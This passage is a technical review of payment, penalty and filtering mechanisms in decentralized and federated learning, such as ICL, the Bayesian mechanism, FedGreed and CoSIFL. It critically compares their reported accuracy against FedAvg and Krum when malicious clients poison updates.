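Peers also depend on the operator. According to BlockEden.xyz, the founder of Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, announced in April 2026 that he was leaving Bittensor and began selling his tokens within hours. The site puts the resulting loss at $900 million in twelve hours. TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* reports that another developer relaunched the subnet four days later with a new mechanism. A fall in a token's price also weakens penalties, because a deposit in tokens deters half as much if the price halves.

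Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, say that an earlier subnet paid only the miner with the best model, which encouraged miners to hoard models instead of sharing them. Crucible Labs recommends that a subnet's owner respond to a confirmed exploit by pausing registration, which stops rewards for everyone, including honest miners, until the owner has fixed the problem.

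### The closest thing to a fine

Prime Intellect, a company that coordinates computers owned by strangers, has used a penalty closer to the fines in the research literature. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), strangers' machines generated answers to mathematics and coding problems, and a trusted cluster used the answers to train a 32-billion-parameter model. If a validator rejected a machine's file, the system slashed the owner's deposit and expelled the machine. The network was a test version, and the description of the rule omits the size of the deposits and the number of owners who lost them.

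Each machine sent a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations along with its answers. Validators could repeat the calculations up to 100 times faster than the machine had generated the text and check whether the fingerprints matched, so they did not have to judge quality. A formula chose the questions for each machine so that nobody could pick the easy ones. An honest machine is unlikely to fail such a check, so a harsh penalty is much safer here than with ICL's noisy test scores. A server in federated learning cannot repeat a hospital's training in this way because it doesn't have the hospital's data.

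None of these networks charges clients according to how their updates affected the model, as ICL proposes, or fines them for using less data than they agreed to, as FACT does. Bittensor lowers rewards for bad work, and INTELLECT-2 imposes a penalty for failing a check on the calculation.

Another way to deal with clients that leave is to give them nothing valuable to take. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split a model with 8.6 billion parameters into seven parts and gave each participating machine only one. A machine that leaves takes only that part, which is of little use by itself. A central gatekeeper checked each new machine's software before admitting it. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and the training loss stayed close to that of a centrally trained model.

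The run recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures, or about two arrivals per contributing machine. Much of this traffic probably came from honest owners whose computers or connections dropped out. A rule that took a deposit from everyone who left without notice would have punished them too.

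## Accuracy compared with federated averaging

Collecting fees takes effort and can drive away honest clients, so a server operator who mainly wants a good model needs to know whether payments improve on FedAvg, which charges nothing. The most direct comparisons come from Wang and colleagues, who developed ICL, and Commey and colleagues, whose server pays a fixed reward for each update that passes a test. Both groups simulated attacks by malicious clients with and without payments. FACT's experiments had no attackers, and OPTION's left out FedAvg.

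### ICL under two attacks

Wang and colleagues divided the training images of three data sets evenly among 100 clients, so all clients had the same kind of data. Each client held 600 images from FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), 500 from CIFAR-10 or 200 from CINIC-10. In each of 100 rounds, a tenth of the participants trained a small neural network, making five passes over their data. Either 20 or 30 percent of the clients were malicious.

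In one attack, a malicious client sends a model whose parameters are random numbers between −0.25 and 0.25. The other attack is label flipping, for example swapping the labels for dogs and cats. Wang and colleagues mistakenly call the first an attack on the training data and the second an attack on the parameters.

Random parameters do far more damage. If three of ten active clients send them, the average keeps only 70 percent of the honest clients' value for each parameter and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.025. The honest clients have to repair this damage in the next round, when new attackers may undo their work. The following table shows each method's best accuracy, in percent, against random parameters.

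| Data set | Malicious clients | FedAvg | γ = 11 | γ = 101 | γ = 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 20% | 87.1 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 86.5 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 55.7 | 54.8 | 68.1 | 67.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 50.1 | 42.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| CINIC-10 | 20% | 45.9 | 44.1 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| CINIC-10 | 30% | 41.0 | 38.6 | 41.2 | 54.7 |

The largest penalty beat FedAvg in all six settings, by 2.3 to 16.3 percentage points. The middle penalty was large enough to improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 but made no difference on FashionMNIST. On CINIC-10 with 30 percent malicious clients, accuracy with the middle penalty averaged 41.2 percent with a spread of 7.8 points, so the penalty probably kept the attackers out in some runs but not in others.

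The smallest penalty was no better than FedAvg, and on CIFAR-10 with 30 percent malicious clients its accuracy was eight points lower. Wang and colleagues say they expected this method to do badly because its penalty is mild. A penalty too mild to deter anyone would explain a result equal to FedAvg's, but not a worse one. More likely, the fees drove out honest clients, which have less reason to pay than clients with bad models, but this is a guess without participation figures. If 25 of the 70 honest clients left and all 30 attackers stayed, the malicious share would rise from 30 to 40 percent.

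Label flipping gave a different picture:

| Data set | Malicious clients | FedAvg | γ = 11 | γ = 101 | γ = 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 20% | 89.6 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.4 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 67.3 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30% | 66.9 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 67.4 |
| CINIC-10 | 20% | 54.3 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| CINIC-10 | 30% | 53.8 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

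Under label flipping, accuracy with the largest penalty ranged from 0.2 points below FedAvg to 0.8 above it, and on FashionMNIST it was slightly below in both settings. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write that it "consistently outperforms FedAvg by a significant margin" across all settings, which is true only for the random-parameter attack. The honest majority largely outweighed the false labels even without a penalty, so a penalty could recover little accuracy. On CIFAR-10, FedAvg with label flippers did about as well as ICL under either attack.

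Reporting the best accuracy also favors FedAvg. When 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random, about 2 percent of rounds contain no attacker. With 20 malicious clients, the figure is about 10 percent. FedAvg's best score probably comes from a round with few or no attackers, and it may be much higher than the score in a typical round. The server also seems to use the same test images to set prices and measure accuracy, which could make every method's scores a little too high.

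### Attackers that leave when the price rises

ICL relies on the price alone to keep out harmful updates, and the simulated attackers leave whenever the expected fee exceeds their estimated benefit. The experiments therefore measure how much accuracy the server gains if attackers respond to prices, but not whether real attackers would.

When 30 percent of clients are malicious, the ten clients FedAvg picks per round include seven honest ones on average. Once the attackers have left, ICL picks a tenth of the 70 remaining clients, which is also seven. Both methods learn from the same number of honest clients, but FedAvg also averages in three bad models. If the attackers ignored the fees, ICL would average in those bad models too, and if the fees drove away honest clients, it would have fewer of them to learn from.

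The server already tests the active clients' models, so it could leave the bad ones out of the average whether or not the attackers cared about money. The experiments compare FedAvg, which uses no test data, with a server that has 10,000 labeled test images, so they can't separate the effect of the fees from that of the test data.

Wang and colleagues did not run a control to separate the effect of the fees from that of discarding models. The server could run FedAvg on the same 100 clients, test each active client's model and discard those beyond ICL's cut-off, without charging anyone. If the accuracy matched ICL's, the fees would have added nothing to it.

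### The Bayesian mechanism against FedAvg and Krum

Commey and colleagues used a harder setting, in which up to half of the 100 clients were malicious and the clients had unequal mixes of classes. They trained a larger network for 40 rounds on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Malicious clients changed every label to the next class, so that a 3 became a 4 and a 9 became a 0. The comparison included the robust aggregation rule Krum.

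The table shows accuracy in percent at the end of training.

| Data set | Malicious clients | FedAvg | Krum | Bayesian mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30% | 95.3 | 85.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | 40% | 87.1 | 87.2 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | 50% | 43.5 | 81.6 | 96.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 30% | 80.7 | 73.7 | 81.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 40% | 78.6 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 50% | 35.4 | 0.33 | 80.7 |

With 30 percent malicious clients, the mechanism was less than two percentage points more accurate than FedAvg. With 50 percent, it was 53.2 points more accurate on MNIST and 45.3 on FashionMNIST. The abstract gives the MNIST advantage as 51.7 points, but that is how much FedAvg's accuracy fell when the share of malicious clients rose from 30 to 50 percent.

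Krum did worse than FedAvg when 30 percent of clients were malicious. It keeps one client's model and ignores the rest, which hurts accuracy when each client has seen many examples of only some classes. Its accuracy on FashionMNIST was 0.33 percent, well below the 10 percent expected from random guessing, although Commey and colleagues call it near-random. A model that is wrong this often has probably learned the false labels, so Krum must have picked malicious clients' updates often enough for the model to learn to predict the class after the correct one.

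Krum assumes that honest clients are in the majority, and half of 100 clients is not a majority. Payment rules that compare clients with each other have the same limit. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) proves this for a rule that pays a client when its answers agree with another client's more often than chance would predict. Suppose there are two equally common classes, honest clients mislabel a share e of the items, and a share p of clients reverse their labels. An honest client's expected payment is then

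½ · (1 − 2p) · (1 − 2e)²

With an error rate of 10 percent, this is 0.13 if 30 percent of clients are malicious and zero if half are. If more than half are malicious, honest clients lose money. The Bayesian mechanism still worked at 50 percent because a server with its own labeled data doesn't need an honest majority.

The payments in this experiment did not affect accuracy, because the malicious clients attacked in every round regardless of what they earned. The whole advantage over FedAvg came from discarding the models that failed the test, so the experiment in effect tested the filter alone.

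Commey and colleagues contrast their method with defenses that need trusted data, such as FLTrust. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small, clean data set and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction to its own. But Commey and colleagues' server also holds 200 clean images, which FedAvg and Krum had no access to. FLTrust would have been a fairer baseline than either, but they did not include it.

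The reported total amounts of money are also hard to interpret. On MNIST, the total is about 30,500 when 30 percent of clients are malicious and 31,200 when half are. These numbers equal an honest client's average profit multiplied by all 100 clients and 40 rounds, as if nobody were malicious. If 50 honest clients each received 10 per round and the others received nothing, the server would pay out about 20,000.

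### The same filter without payments

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) studied the filter by itself in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, simulating ten clients with similar data, five of them malicious. The server measures the loss of each client's model on trusted data, splits the clients into low-loss and high-loss groups, and averages only the first. It doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers. ICL sets its initial cut-off in a similar way, so the two cut-offs would often be nearly the same.

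The attack lasted from round 15 of 50 to the end. The researchers averaged accuracy over the rounds under attack and repeated each simulation three times. They used separate images for filtering and for measuring accuracy, which avoids the overlap in ICL's experiments. Label flipping here reverses the order of the classes, so 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. In the noise attack, malicious clients add large random numbers to an honest update. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several updates instead of keeping one.

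| Data set | Attack | FedAvg | Krum | Multi-Krum | Loss filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 98.4 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | Label flipping | 36.7 | 48.7 | 49.8 | 98.4 |
| MNIST | Noise | 11.7 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 67.3 | 60.3 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flipping | 31.8 | 60.2 | 65.1 | 64.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 12.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 | 64.9 |

With half the clients malicious and no payments, the filter lost at most about two points of accuracy under any attack. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum performed equally well, although the researchers gave it the number of malicious clients. On MNIST, both versions of Krum failed against label flipping because the attackers' updates were as similar to each other as the honest clients' updates were.

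The noise attack resembles the random parameters in ICL's experiments, where FedAvg's accuracy also collapsed. On CIFAR-10, the filter came within about two points of the accuracy without an attack, using the kind of test data that ICL's server already has. This result shows that a server can get most of the benefit without charging clients. The filter's accuracy can't be compared directly with ICL's because the experiments used different networks, numbers of clients and shares of attackers.

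### Why one honest client can be enough

Kritharakis and colleagues also explain why trusted data protect the model. Consider the simplest filter, in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on its own data. Whatever the attackers send, the chosen model does at least as well on those data as any honest client's model. If the server's estimate of the loss is never off by more than δ, then

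loss of the chosen model ≤ average loss of the honest models + 2δ

The two δs cover the errors in judging the chosen model and the honest ones. If the honest models have an average loss of 0.50 and δ is 0.03, the chosen model's loss is at most 0.56. The formula doesn't include the attackers' models or any payment. The guarantee requires at least one honest client and a large enough test sample.

Keeping only one model wastes the work of the other honest clients. In *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025), the server sorts the models by their loss on its own data, starts with the best, and averages in the next one as long as this lowers the loss. Suppose the best model has a loss of 0.50. Adding the second lowers the loss to 0.42 and the third to 0.39, but the fourth raises it to 0.80. The server then stops and uses the average of the first three. The result is never worse on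 the server's data than the best single model, so the same kind of guarantee applies.

### Clients with unlike data

FedGreed's experiments also gave clients different mixes of classes and made three, five or eight of the ten clients malicious. A parameter controlled how uneven the mixes were, with 1 giving a mild difference and 0.1 a strong one. The next table shows accuracy with five malicious clients, averaged over the rounds under attack.

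| Data set | Difference | Attack | FedAvg | Multi-Krum | FedGreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | Mild | Label flipping | 32.7 | 54.0 | 86.6 |
| FashionMNIST | Mild | Noise | 10.0 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| FashionMNIST | Strong | Label flipping | 38.5 | 43.8 | 72.4 |
| FashionMNIST | Strong | Noise | 14.0 | 71.9 | 11.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mild | Label flipping | 30.9 | 22.7 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mild | Noise | 10.8 | 11.0 | 61.6 |
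| CIFAR-10 | Strong | Label flipping | 25.8 | 20.7 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Strong | Noise | 10.6 | 16.2 | 10.1 |

Commey and colleagues set the same parameter to 0.5, between these two values. With half the clients flipping labels, their accuracy was 80.7 percent on FashionMNIST, between FedGreed's 72.4 and 86.6, and 96.7 percent on MNIST, between FedGreed's 94.2 and 97.9. The set-ups differ in several ways. FedGreed had ten clients and a server with thousands of images, and its researchers averaged accuracy over rounds instead of taking the final round's. Even so, FedGreed, a filter without payments, was about as accurate as one would expect the Bayesian mechanism to be.

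FedGreed also kept working with eight malicious clients out of ten when the data differed only mildly between clients. Against label flipping on MNIST, it reached 96.8 percent accuracy, while FedAvg's model reached 1.1 percent because most clients were training it on wrong labels.

FedGreed's filter failed when malicious clients sent noise and clients' data differed strongly. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10 percent, the level of random guessing, even with only three malicious clients. A model from an honest client with only a few classes can score as badly as a noisy model, so the filter may choose the noisy model. On FashionMNIST, FedGreed reached 11.7 percent, while Multi-Krum, which uses only the distances between updates and no test data, reached 71.9 percent.

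Neither ICL nor the Bayesian mechanism was tested on this combination. ICL's clients had similar data. In the tests by Commey and colleagues, the clients' data differed less than in the settings where FedGreed failed, and the only attack was label flipping.

Newer defenses tend to combine methods. *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) has the server discard updates that point too far from the direction its own data would move the model, or that seem unlikely to lower its loss. Because some harmful updates can still get through, the server then applies a robust aggregation rule to the rest. It trains the result further on its own data, and none of these steps requires payment.

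### CoSIFL, where payments can change the training

A filter can only remove bad updates, but payments might also improve a model by persuading clients to use more or better data. The accuracy experiments with ICL and the Bayesian mechanism don't test this effect, because every active honest client trains on a fixed amount of data. *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025) lets clients decide how many samples to use per training step.

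In CoSIFL, the server splits a fixed pot of money among clients according to their batch size, the quality of their data and the reliability of their warnings about a damaged model. Suppose the pot is 100, two equally good clients share it, and each sample costs 1. Each client does best with 25 samples, which earns it 50 and costs it 25. If the server rates one client's data half as highly, both cut back to about 22 samples, because the stronger client needs fewer samples to compete and the weaker one gains less from adding them.

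To protect against attacks, each client tests the joint model on private data and raises an alarm if the model does much worse than the client's own previous model. The server then compares the models of the clients that raised an alarm with those of the clients that did not, and ignores the group that appears malicious. If the alarm seems justified, the server goes back to the previous joint model. It bans clients that it repeatedly judges to be malicious, but they have a chance to return.

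Xie and colleagues tested this on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10 or 50 clients and more demanding attacks than the earlier studies. These included reversing the sign of an update and an adaptive attack that pushes the joint model opposite to its normal direction. The researchers raised the share of malicious clients from 10 to 40 and then to 80 percent while making the clients' data less alike. CoSIFL did best in every setting. Krum and a rule that takes the median of each parameter no longer gave any protection when 80 percent of clients were malicious.

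The useful comparison is with Siren+, an earlier system that also relies on clients' alarms but pays nobody. Siren+ and FLTrust both defended the model well when 10 or 40 percent of clients were malicious, and CoSIFL outperformed them mainly at 80 percent. In another test, the server had no defense for the first ten rounds while malicious clients reversed the signs of their updates. After the server turned on its defenses, CoSIFL recovered to about 90 percent accuracy by round 50, and Siren+ recovered more slowly.

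Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the payments, but CoSIFL also selects clients by their speed, cost and data quality, which could account for some or all of it. They did not run CoSIFL with the payments switched off. The simulated clients also choose their batch sizes using the formula the theory assumes. The convergence proof requires fewer than half the clients to be malicious, so it does not cover the 80 percent setting, where CoSIFL's advantage was clearest.

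In the reported results, CoSIFL has a much lower server cost than three other payment schemes. With 100 clients, for example, its cost is 3,509, compared with 20,310 to 28,333 for the others. This cost combines the rewards with the model's loss and a charge for attacks and false alarms. The comparison does not include a server that pays nothing.

### Attackers and free-riders that the tests leave out

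The attackers in these experiments do not try to pass the server's test. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that malicious clients act independently, and the malicious clients in Commey and colleagues' experiments flip every label. The adaptive attack in CoSIFL is stronger, but it targets the joint model and is not designed to avoid alarms. If an attacker's model passes, FedGreed's guarantee limits how much it can increase the loss on the server's data, but not the damage from a hidden trigger that changes the model's answer only for a few chosen images.

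Free-riders are absent from the accuracy comparisons, although they are one of the main reasons for charging fees. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (2026) included four of them among 30 clients whose MNIST data differed, along with a client that re-sent updates from five rounds earlier. Two free-riders sent updates of zero and two sent small random numbers. Late in training, the random updates regularly passed a fixed quality threshold. A privacy-preserving version of the scheme pays every client above the threshold the same amount, so these two free-riders earned as much as honest clients. The standard version bases rewards on the quality score itself and still penalized them. This difference would hardly affect final accuracy, because such small updates barely change the model.
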